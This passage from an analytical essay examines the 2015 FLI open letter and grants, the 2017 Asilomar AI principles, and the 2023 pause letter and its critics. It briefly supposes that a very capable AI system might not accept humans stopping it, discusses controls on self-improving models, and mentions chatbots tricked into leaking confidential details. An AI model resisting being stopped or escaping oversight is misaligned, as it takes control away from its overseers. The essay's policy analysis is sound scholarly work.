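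The recipients worked on very different things:

- Nick Bostrom's proposal for a policy research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge received $1.5 million, the largest sum, as the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* shows.
- Heather Roff studied how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", for which the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* gives a figure of $136,000.
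- Katja Grace's AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI may arrive, received $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that this and a smaller grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.
- Dietterich worked on systems that notice when a situation is unlike anything their designers foresaw and then act cautiously or ask for help.
- Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, proposed a system that acts as its human operator would have acted if consulted.

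Russell, Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, three of the first five names on the letter, soon received grants and went on to do the research it recommended. That isn't improper, since they signed before the programme existed, but a grant holder's safety research may be motivated more by the grant than by a sense of duty.

Eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy reported the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy itself thought nine projects were promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme, and four others were particularly likely to help the field grow. It also thought eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. This assessment relied heavily on Dewey's opinions. He had helped draft the letter and run the grants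 before joining Open Philanthropy, so he was partly judging his own work.

The follow-up also describes an effect on public funding. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Government agencies have far more money than the institute did, so this may have mattered more than several of the institute's grants.

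On 31 December 2015, *AI Magazine*, published by the professional society AAAI, printed the Future of Life Institute's open letter as a letter to the editor. The magazine credits ten authors, who are the first ten prominent signatories listed on the institute's website, in the same order. It doesn't credit Tegmark and Dewey, who helped draft the letter. Publication brought the letter to AAAI members' attention but didn't make it AAAI policy.

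### How much of the later growth came from the letter

Research on AI safety has grown greatly since then. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from the three main machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, applied a similar method to ten conferences and found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

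Shares are a better measure than raw numbers because the whole field grew. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at four leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 at five in 2024, so a topic that kept the same share would have grown about tenfold. But shares depend heavily on definitions. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported a Georgetown University estimate that safety made up 2% of AI research, compared with 0.3% in the conference count for 2019.

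The timing suggests that the letter was not the main cause. Four years after its release, when most of the first grants had run out, safety was still a tiny part of the three conferences. Its share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had made the behaviour of language models of public and commercial interest. Headcounts show a similar pattern. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work and 500 in policy and other non-technical work, with slow technical growth until about 2020. Its figure of roughly 50 for 2015 is too high, as its author accepted, because the model assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it was founded. One reader who was in the field at the time guessed that the number was at most 30.

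Few of the later papers can be traced to the institute's funding. Eight credit the Future of Life Institute in their acknowledgements, and 120 credit Open Philanthropy. This undercounts the papers funded by the 2015 programme, because the count starts in 2019 and most of the programme's three-year grants would have ended by late 2018. But as the number of papers has grown, the share linked to a known safety organisation or funder has also fallen, from 5 of the 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available.

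The subjects have changed too. The largest is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, which has 657 papers but isn't a heading in the 2015 document. Formal verification, the document's first technical topic, isn't among the 17 kinds of safety research in the count, although some of it may be in a separate category for reliability. Christiano's project continues more clearly in "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems whose work is too complex for people to check unaided, which accounts for 164 papers. The count also includes training models to follow instructions, which companies would want for their products even without an open letter.

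Early work can matter a lot when a field is small. Open Philanthropy believed that the grants programme, which grew out of the letter, had made safety research seem more legitimate. A student who took up the subject in 2015 could have been supervising others by 2023. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was on the panel that reviewed the grant proposals. But people who already cared about safety were more likely to sign, apply for grants and build careers in it, so their later work would look much the same whether or not the letter had influenced them. The letter led to much of the first $7 million or so and probably influenced some of the foundation's wording. Nobody has measured its effect on the thousand or so papers in 2026, but it probably accounts for only a small share of them.

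## The 2017 Asilomar principles and what "should" requires

The 2015 letter was about what researchers should study. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar to find out whether they also agreed on how people should build and use AI. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. According to the institute, the 2017 conference lasted two and a half days and followed a workshop for recipients of its research grants. Some of those who voted on the principles had therefore probably received money from the organisers.

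### From a list of views to 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the institute arrived at the text:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology.
2. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and additions, and then revised the draft heavily.
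4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft. They added several principles, improved others and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one.
5. The organisers polled all the attendees on every version. They kept 23 principles, each with support from at least 90%.

In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes taking part in the group discussions. He thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes". A philosophy professor calmly led his table to agreement, but he heard that people at other tables almost came to blows. People rarely argue that fiercely over platitudes, so some participants must have thought the wording mattered.

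Under the 90% rule, slightly more than a tenth of the attendees could block any sentence. Suppose 100 people vote on "No team should release a system until outside experts have tested it". If 12 of them work for companies that would have to wait, and all 12 vote no, the sentence fails with 88% support. "Teams should cooperate on safety" requires no sacrifice from those 12 people, so it passes. A sentence is likely to pass such a poll if it is obvious, if accepting it requires little sacrifice, or if people with different opinions can each interpret it to fit their views. One advantage of the rule is that a bare majority can't impose its views on everyone else.

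The organisers also applied the rule to each principle separately, but a signature covers the whole list. If every principle had exactly 90% support and attendees judged each one independently, about 9% would have supported all 23 (0.9²³ ≈ 0.09). The true figure was probably much higher, because some principles may have had more support and people who like one tend to like others. Still, someone could have voted against several principles and then signed the whole list.

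The poll covered all attendees, including guests from other fields, so 90% agreement among them is not the same as 90% agreement among AI researchers. One guest, Alexander, had protested that he was "totally unqualified" to come, yet his vote apparently counted as much as a machine-learning professor's. Patrick Lin, an ethicist who attended, told Gizmodo that the exercise was especially hard because the field had "no cohesive identity". That also makes it hard to treat the result as the norm of a single profession.

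### Agreeing on a sentence without agreeing on its meaning

Principle 19, "Capability Caution", is that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since there is no consensus about them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed it and said of course he agreed, because scientists shouldn't make unjustified assumptions about anything. But he added in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that the principle bothered him, because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon and that people should worry about it. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also signed, but thought safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

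The sentence supports neither Weld's worry nor Yampolskiy's policy. If you don't know how deep a lake is, you shouldn't assume that you can stand in it. That is a reason to wear a life jacket, but it isn't evidence that the lake is deep, or that lakes are more dangerous than roads. Reporting in 2017 that both men endorsed "Capability Caution" would have been accurate, but it would have hidden the fact that one of them considered the subject a distraction from more urgent problems.

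Weld had concerns about the wording of many other principles and wished the list had ranked them by importance. He signed because he liked their spirit and thought it important to move forward, even with an imperfect text. Those are sensible reasons, but readers could not infer them from his signature.

### Who must do what

Philosophers distinguish between what ought to be the case and what somebody ought to do. "Children ought to have enough to eat" describes how the world should be, while "Parents ought to feed their children" gives particular people a task. Most of the Asilomar principles only describe how the world should be. Only four (5, 9, 16 and 19) have the people who are to act as the subject of the sentence, and in principle 16 those people are simply "humans".

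The drafters usually wrote "should", but used "must" in principles 13, 21 and 22. Engineers who write internet standards use "must" for an absolute requirement and "should" for one that allows justified exceptions. If the Asilomar drafters meant something similar, then principles 21 and 22 are the strictest of those about catastrophe, although neither specifies who must comply.

| Principle | Who must act | What they must do | What would clearly be a breach |
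|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Race avoidance | "teams developing AI systems" | cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety | refusing all cooperation and skipping tests to get ahead |
| 9. Responsibility | "designers and builders of advanced AI systems" | help shape the moral consequences of how people use and misuse their systems | no single act; hiding a known danger comes closest |
| 19. Capability caution | "we" | avoid assuming that AI will stay below some level | planning as if human-level AI were impossible |
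| 20. Importance | nobody named | plan for advanced AI with care that matches its importance | making no plans at all |
| 21. Risks | nobody named | plan for and reduce risks in proportion to their expected impact | declaring a large risk and doing nothing about it |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | nobody named | keep self-improving or self-copying systems under strict control | running such a system with no controls |
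| 23. Common good | nobody named | develop superintelligence only for all humanity and in line with widely shared ideals | openly building it for one country or company |

Hardly anyone would openly do the things in the last column. People are far more likely to argue about conduct between clear breach and clear compliance, where the wording helps least.

Principle 9 is more definite when a builder knows something that others don't. A researcher interviewed by the Future of Life Institute recalled a speaker who showed software for drive-by-wire cars, which replace mechanical controls with electronics. The software had all kinds of safety risks, and only the person building it knew about them. An engineer in that position who keeps quiet has plausibly failed in her responsibility, because nobody else can give the warning. But this reasoning covers only the dangers she knows about, while the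 principle is about the use and misuse of AI in general.

The effort principle 21 requires depends on a probability that the drafters left open. Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If someone thinks AI has a one in a hundred chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. At one in a million, it is 8,000. People holding either estimate can sign the principle, although those with the higher one should then support an effort thousands of times larger. Weld endorsed the principle, asking "How could I disagree?", but worried that it implicitly assumed the existential risk was significant.

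This makes principle 21 easiest to apply to people who have published an estimate. If the head of a company puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the company spends almost nothing on preventing it, critics can compare the two figures without settling what the true risk is.

Under principle 23, people may develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Any developer can claim to meet that condition, so the clearest restriction is the phrase "rather than one state or organization". But a company also works for its shareholders. If the principle rules out all private gain, no ordinary company could comply. If it allows some, the signatories failed to say how much.

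### When a rival releases first

Suppose a company called Alder plans ten weeks of safety testing for a new model. In the fourth week its rival, Birch, releases a similar model, and Alder releases its own the next day. Has Alder breached principle 5?

Alder could reply that it cut no corners because four weeks of testing was enough. The signatories didn't define "safety standards", so critics can't point to an agreed minimum. But Alder had planned six more weeks of testing, and Birch's release can't have made them unnecessary, because it changed the market and not Alder's model. The reply would work only if Alder had learned something reassuring about its own model in the meantime.

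A better defence is that Alder couldn't cooperate alone, and Birch wouldn't cooperate. Weld saw the same difficulty in principle 18, on avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. He pointed out that it takes two to race and each side can blame the other, so "what force does the principle have?" Alder can use this defence only if it tried to cooperate, for example by offering to share test results or agree on a minimum set of tests. Even then, it could have finished its own tests without Birch's help. Principle 5 doesn't clearly require that, although safe testing is its obvious purpose. So if Alder asked and Birch refused, Alder followed the principle's wording but not its purpose.

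People at the conference had foreseen this kind of case. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes a discussion of two teams equally close to superintelligence. If being first brings a big enough advantage, both will probably skip the safety tests. Alexander concluded that this called for regulation within countries and cooperation between them. He also noted that the attendees were mostly American and European and lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, with whom they might have needed to cooperate.

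Bicchieri's account of norms explains why principle 5 is weakest when it is most needed. If Alder follows the principle only while it believes its rivals do, Birch's early release removes Alder's reason to comply.

### When a company uses AI to build its next model

Principle 22 covers AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly make them better or more numerous. In recursive self-improvement, each version helps to build a better version, which then helps to build the next. A company that uses its current model to develop a successor might be doing this to a greater or lesser degree:

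- The model writes code, and engineers check all of it.
- The model plans and runs experiments, and researchers decide which results to use.
- The model chooses the research direction, and people only approve the finished successor.
- Each model trains its successor and puts it to work without asking anyone.

Principle 22 clearly requires strict controls on a company whose models replace themselves without human approval. A company whose engineers check every line of code can reasonably deny that it has built a self-improving system, but it could become the first kind of company in small steps, without ever deciding to build such a system. The word "designed" makes this easier, because the company may have designed its model as a general programming assistant. Since the danger comes from what the model does, it would make more sense to apply the principle based on how a company uses a model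 than on the model's original purpose.

The signatories didn't define "strict safety and control measures". At a minimum, a company would presumably test each new model before giving it access to the code and computers that will produce the next one, make sure people could still stop the process, and let somebody outside the research team check the results. It would also decide in advance which test results would make it stop. Without that decision, a company could test every model carefully and continue no matter what it found, and it would be odd to call such measures strict.

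Even a company that wants to be strict may be unable to. When models do research faster than people can read it, the company has to slow the models down or let AI systems check one another. Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) make a stronger claim in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Federation of German Scientists. They expect that at some point people will be unable to follow the self-improvement of a strong AI, meaning one that can learn and develop in general, and that control will then be impossible. If they are right, no measure introduced after that point could be strict enough, so people would have to prepare every safeguard beforehand or not build the system.

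However, they assume this rather than prove it. People can sometimes control what they don't fully understand. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still refuse the operation. But that works only if the surgeon accepts the refusal, and safety researchers are unsure whether a very capable AI system would.

### Objections and replies

Bill Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, explained why he would not sign the principles. Their two transparency rules say that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm (principle 7), and that a system involved in a court's decision should provide an explanation that a competent person can check (principle 8). Hibbard thought this much too narrow. He expected many effects of advanced AI to be too subtle to notice, such as a talking companion gradually changing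 its owner's political opinions, so he wanted developers to tell everyone the purpose and means of every advanced system. Otherwise the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and to settle their ambiguities reasonably. He pointed to Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software.

One objection is that publishing how advanced AI works would help people who want to misuse it. Hibbard answered that data are harder to get than algorithms, and that a better algorithm puts a competitor ahead by only a year or so. His answer is weaker when a developer publishes a trained model, because anyone who copies it benefits from the training data without collecting them. A developer could address much of his concern by publishing what a system is for and how it influences its users, while keeping the model secret.

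Hibbard also believed that signing would mean accepting what the principles left out. Signing a statement doesn't usually mean that, since a person who signs "Drivers should stop at red lights" hasn't accepted drunk driving. But he had a point about these principles, because they were meant to guide the development of AI as a whole, and leaving a subject out of such a list suggests that it matters less. Because he gave reasons for refusing, people also learned more about his views than they learned about Weld's from Weld's signature.

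Other critics object that nobody enforces the principles. Bartosch and colleagues call them a proposal for a "voluntary commitment", though the text contains no promises. They add that many of the terms would have to be defined before anyone could apply them, and they ask who has the right to do so. They also doubt that scientists are as free to cooperate as the drafters seem to assume, because profit and national security influence what researchers work on. They draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, where governments could not rely on mutual trust and had to be able to check on one another.

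A harsher charge is that such principles mainly improve the image of the people who sign them. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) cites several critics who regard ethical principles as a way for companies to avoid regulation and public scrutiny. It also cites a review of AI ethics guidelines in which Attard-Frost and colleagues concluded that competition and secrecy in business undermine principles such as fairness and transparency. Blue and Hogan object that the public had no say in Asilomar's agenda and that leading critics of the industry, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, neither attended nor signed.

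They are right that the process was closed, and Hibbard also complained that he had not been invited. Some of their other claims are less convincing. They write that much of the conference was about topics such as getting round regulation, but one session description they quote is about making laws and treaties fairer and more ethical. They also say that the principles distract from existing harms, but only principle 21 explicitly mentions existential risk, while others concern privacy, courts and sharing wealth.

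The charge about image depends on who gains from a signature. In its 2018 announcement of California's support, the Future of Life Institute listed endorsements from "AI research leaders" at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. They endorsed the principles as individuals, so their employers could get some of the credit without agreeing to anything. A university professor with no product to sell has much less to gain.

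Some defenders accept that people will ignore the principles but still think them worth having. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn (2017), in *Susan Schneider Interview*, that principle 4, on cooperation and transparency among researchers, was "a nice ideal" which some organisations and governments might not follow, but she thought it important to set out the guidelines anyway. This is a good reply only if somebody then uses them, for example an engineer who quotes principle 5 to a manager who wants to skip a test.

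Alexander's account suggests a benefit that needs no enforcement. One speaker at the conference told of a young researcher who hid his work on AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Both could have worked openly if they had known. A public gathering where respected people applaud the subject can end this secrecy, and so can a list of their names. But Alexander also joked that the conference created common knowledge of an agreement "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Even a partly illusory agreement could make safety research respectable, but it wouldn't give researchers a reliable idea of how their colleagues would behave.

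### What California and others did with the principles

The Future of Life Institute announced that on 30 August 2018 the State of California "unanimously adopted legislation" in support of the principles. This was a concurrent resolution, by which the two houses express an opinion without making a law. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints all 23 principles and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI and related public policy. It gives a task only to the chief clerk of the Assembly, who must send copies to the resolution's author. The institute acknowledged that the principles do not establish enforceable policies. In the same announcement, one of its staff said that the world needed new norms against dangerous races, while the resolution's sponsor, Kevin Kiley, said that it would help to reinforce California's "competitive edge".

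Legislators tried again in June 2023 with an almost identical text, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023). The Assembly passed it 74 to 0 on 14 August. The Senate referred it to its judiciary committee on 23 August, and it went no further. Its official status is "Failed", and Plural's *ACR 96* (2023), an independent record, also shows no vote in the Senate. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, wrongly lists it as enacted in November 2024. California did complete another AI resolution on 23 August, the California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), which supports the principles in the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and expresses a commitment to examining and implementing them.

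Like some of the signatories, the legislators' advisers read more into the principles than the text supports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) describes them as intended to put people's wellbeing above corporate profits, but none of the 23 mentions profits. The committee's staff also listed four AI bills from the same session, including one that would require California to inventory the high-risk automated decision systems its agencies use. So legislators who endorsed voluntary principles were at least considering binding rules too, which is some evidence against the fear that principles take the place of laws.

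The 2023 resolution also lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people as signatories. The total, 5,720, is the same as the one on the institute's website in April 2026, so either nobody signed for almost three years or the institute stopped updating the number. Either way, the total is poor evidence of what AI researchers think now, especially since many of them entered the field after 2017.

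There is some evidence that the principles had influence outside California, but it is hard to weigh. Bartosch and colleagues name two early effects: the University of Montreal began drafting its own principles for responsible AI in 2017, and about 60 scientists from 30 countries called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean research institute, over its work with an arms company. A link to Montreal is plausible, since Yoshua Bengio worked there and had signed the Asilomar principles. The boycott may owe more to the separate campaign against autonomous weapons, which began before the conference. Blue and Hogan, citing a survey of AI principles by Fjeld and colleagues, write that the Asilomar principles helped set the agenda for later frameworks. That is likely for such an early and prominent text, but later drafters could have reached ideas as general as safety and privacy without it. The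 Future of Life Institute used the principles more directly when it quoted principle 20 in its 2023 call for a pause.

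## The 2023 pause letter and the demand that others stop

It would be hard to prove that a company had broken an Asilomar principle. The letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in March 2023 made a more definite request, which a company could openly refuse. The letter quotes principle 20 and complains that such careful planning "is not happening".

### What the signatories asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a public and verifiable six-month halt to training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and for a government moratorium if that failed. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The letter also called for developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated material, and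 liability for harm caused by AI.

They didn't ask for an end to AI research. Laboratories could go on improving existing systems, and companies could go on selling them.

The protocols were the most demanding part. Any system that followed them was supposed to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase borrowed from the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. A footnote cites the OECD's AI principles in support, but those rule out only "unreasonable" safety risks, which is a much weaker standard. A car that occasionally kills a careful driver may pose a reasonable risk, but it is not safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The pause was to last "at least" six months, with no upper limit, so someone who thinks no protocol could meet the stricter standard could still sign, but she would be supporting a pause that might never end.

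The signatories also cited OpenAI in support of their demand. The company had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast their use of computing power grows. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now." Their stated position differed from OpenAI's only on when such limits should begin.

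### A threshold that was hard to apply

The letter set its threshold at models more powerful than GPT-4, but "power" has no agreed unit. A model may write better code than GPT-4 and do worse on law exams. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the signatories had not defined the word or explained how anyone would verify a pause. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made the same complaint about the threshold in a Reuters story carried by Pakistan Today. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, thought the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Laboratories also find out how capable a model is by testing it after training, but the signatories wanted them to stop before training it.

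In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), its staff suggested measuring the total computation in a training run instead. For language models, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model, and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion word fragments, needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The laboratory knows this figure in advance, because it has to reserve the chips, and an inspector could estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run.

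But the staff proposed only "some threshold", without giving a number. OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so its competitors could not know exactly where the limit was. The staff also described the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", although a model's size alone doesn't determine how much computation its training takes. A model with 50 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion word fragments is half the size of the one above but needs the same computation.

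A limit on computation would also have missed some kinds of progress. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that by early 2023 new capabilities no longer came mainly from larger models, but from linking models together and connecting them to other software. If that was right, a laboratory could have respected the limit while its products became steadily more powerful. Still, a limit on computation is much more useful than a limit on "power" because outsiders can check it.

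### Who wrote it and who signed it

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of it when someone asked them to sign. At Asilomar, participants could argue for changes to the wording before they voted. In 2023 most signatories could only accept the whole text or decline, so their signatures are weaker evidence than Bengio's that they agreed with the details.

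The list of names was unreliable at first. Somebody shared the letter on social media before its official release, and pranksters added people who had not signed. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions Yann LeCun of Meta and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, among the false names. The institute then improved its checks, but assured readers only that the names at the top of the list were genuine. The institute now states on its website that every published signature goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It labels a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or they have publicly declared that they signed.

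The published signature totals are also confusing. On 31 March 2023, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures. The institute's FAQ has the same date but lists over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, presumably because staff kept updating the page. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, put the total at over 50,000 after less than two months. Yet in September the institute claimed only "more than 30,000", and its counter stood at 31,810 in August 2026. Most likely, 50,000 people filled in the form and about 30,000 entries passed the checks. If so, the lower figure is the better one to cite.

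### What the signatories expected

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know why people had signed the letter. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to almost every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through one of two online forms, with questions such as whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

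Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Several thought it unrealistic or even the wrong step, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics and AI in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he signed because on average it fitted his beliefs.

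They had other reasons for signing:

- Some wanted to help developers slow down. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.
- Others wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would.
- Many wanted to reach the public. James Koppel, who was most worried about extinction, would do a lot to persuade even one person to take the risks more seriously. Joe Kwon, who works on more immediate problems, would be happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed.

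A person can sincerely ask for something without expecting to get it, as a prisoner does when he asks for an unlikely pardon. So most of these signatures could still be sincere requests in Searle's sense. Some are more doubtful. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, told the students during a discussion of regulation that he didn't want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing". Both were sincerely worried about AI, but they expressed that worry by signing a request they apparently didn't want granted.

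What signatories expected matters for norms as well as for sincerity, because Bicchieri's conditional followers wait for signs that others will comply. If signatories didn't expect laboratories to pause, their names gave a laboratory head no reason to think that her competitors would. Reiner's idea of "cover" is more promising because it doesn't require everyone to stop. A manager who already wants to delay a release can point to the letter when her board asks why.

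The study has serious limits, and Struckman and Kupiec admit to a tiny sample and an obvious sampling bias. They wrote the paper for a course, without peer review. Only 37 of the 143 people they emailed contributed. Even if none of those 37 had expected a pause, the other 106 (74% of the people contacted) might all have expected one. Most of the named contributors work at universities, so the study provides little evidence about signatories who run AI companies. They also did nearly all the interviews in late April and early May, when the proposed pause had already met heavy criticism, so some people may have remembered their earlier hopes as more modest than they were.

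Struckman and Kupiec later published a shorter version, based on the same 37 people, with the ACM, a professional society for computing. They wrote that many of the interviewees had neither expected a pause nor argued for one, which is a stronger claim about fewer people. MIT News quotes a report in Wired that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". That fairly describes the people who answered, but applying it to thirty thousand signatories would be a mistake.

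### The critics and the institute's replies

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that misinformation, the effect on work, and safety were among the main risks of AI. But they thought the drafters had chosen a speculative version of each and ignored the harm already happening. On misinformation, they worried less about propaganda than about people trusting AI too much, because spreading a lie is harder than writing one. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On work, they pointed to companies that had used artists' pictures without paying, and to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. On safety, users had already tricked nearly every chatbot into revealing confidential details. A pause in training would solve none of these problems, because the models were already in use.

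The institute replied that it cared about present harms too and had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against them. That answers the charge of indifference, but it doesn't show that a pause would help anyone whom existing models had harmed. On the other hand, Narayanan and Kapoor assumed that talk of distant dangers takes attention away from present ones, and the interviews with signatories are some evidence against this. Vardi signed although he wanted to deal with the "clear and present danger", and Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. They thought a famous letter would help people notice such problems.

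*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was the letter's first reference, which made a complaint from its four listed authors more awkward for the institute. Mitchell, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major responded in a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023), Gebru's research organisation. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, and noted that they had proposed them in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. Bender had written on Twitter that the dangers were power concentrated in a few people's hands, oppression, and damage to the environment and to the supply of reliable information, not "too powerful" AI. The paper supports the letter's claim that language models cause harm, but not its case that the next models might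 escape human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accused the drafters of "criti-hype", meaning criticism that makes a product seem more impressive than it is. The drafters had relied on OpenAI's own report that GPT-4 did well on exams written for people, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought such results were weak evidence of its usefulness at work. The institute answered that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost every task, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. That argument, like the 2015 comparison with home insurance, can justify precautions without certainty, but critics can still ask whether a pause is a sensible precaution.

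Some thought a pause could not work at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, and that a model about as capable as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. This is a strong argument against trying to withdraw models that people already have, but a weaker one against pausing the largest training runs, since the institute pointed out that very few developers could carry them out. If training kept getting cheaper, more developers could do so, and a long pause would become harder to enforce than a short one.

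Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food. He also thought that only governments could enforce it, and that they would set a terrible precedent by halting technology they didn't understand. Fortune (2023) reported that BCS, the British professional body for computing, thought the pause would help "bad actors". The institute answered concerns about other countries by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. But it also expected the necessary rules to take much longer than six months, and the signatories had asked for "at least" that long. A pause long enough for governments to write the rules would probably also give competitors time to catch up.

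Mitchell suspected that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving more than €3.5 million. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that the campaign was not an attempt to hinder OpenAI. The donation is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it can't explain why Bengio and Russell supported them.

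### The six months that followed

The institute counted the six months from 22 March to 22 September 2023. On 21 September, The Guardian (2023) reported that the letter had failed to stop companies developing their most ambitious systems. Tegmark, the institute's head, blamed a "race to the bottom" and said he had never expected the letter to stop them, which made him about as doubtful as the people the two students had interviewed. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, said in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that he had supported the letter to make AI experts' growing fears known and to see how people would respond.

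It is harder to say whether companies slowed down. Reiner believed they had, but added that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone. Without an agreed threshold or anyone to check compliance, outsiders couldn't tell which training runs the signatories would have counted as violations.

Governments did not impose the moratorium either. The institute reported that the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks and the White House had called emergency meetings. It credited its letter for this activity, but politicians had also seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 for themselves, and some of the meetings would probably have happened anyway. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that there had been plenty of talk and "photo opportunities" but no new laws, and that no major company had committed to openness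 about its training data.

By 19 July 2023 Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, had launched his own AI company, xAI, which according to Fortune he described as an attempt to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction. He had also co-founded OpenAI and been its biggest initial donor, before leaving its board in 2018. A company as new as xAI is unlikely to have trained anything more powerful than GPT-4 before the six months ended. So Musk may never have done exactly what he had asked others not to do, but he was preparing to compete in a race he had asked them to suspend.

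### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

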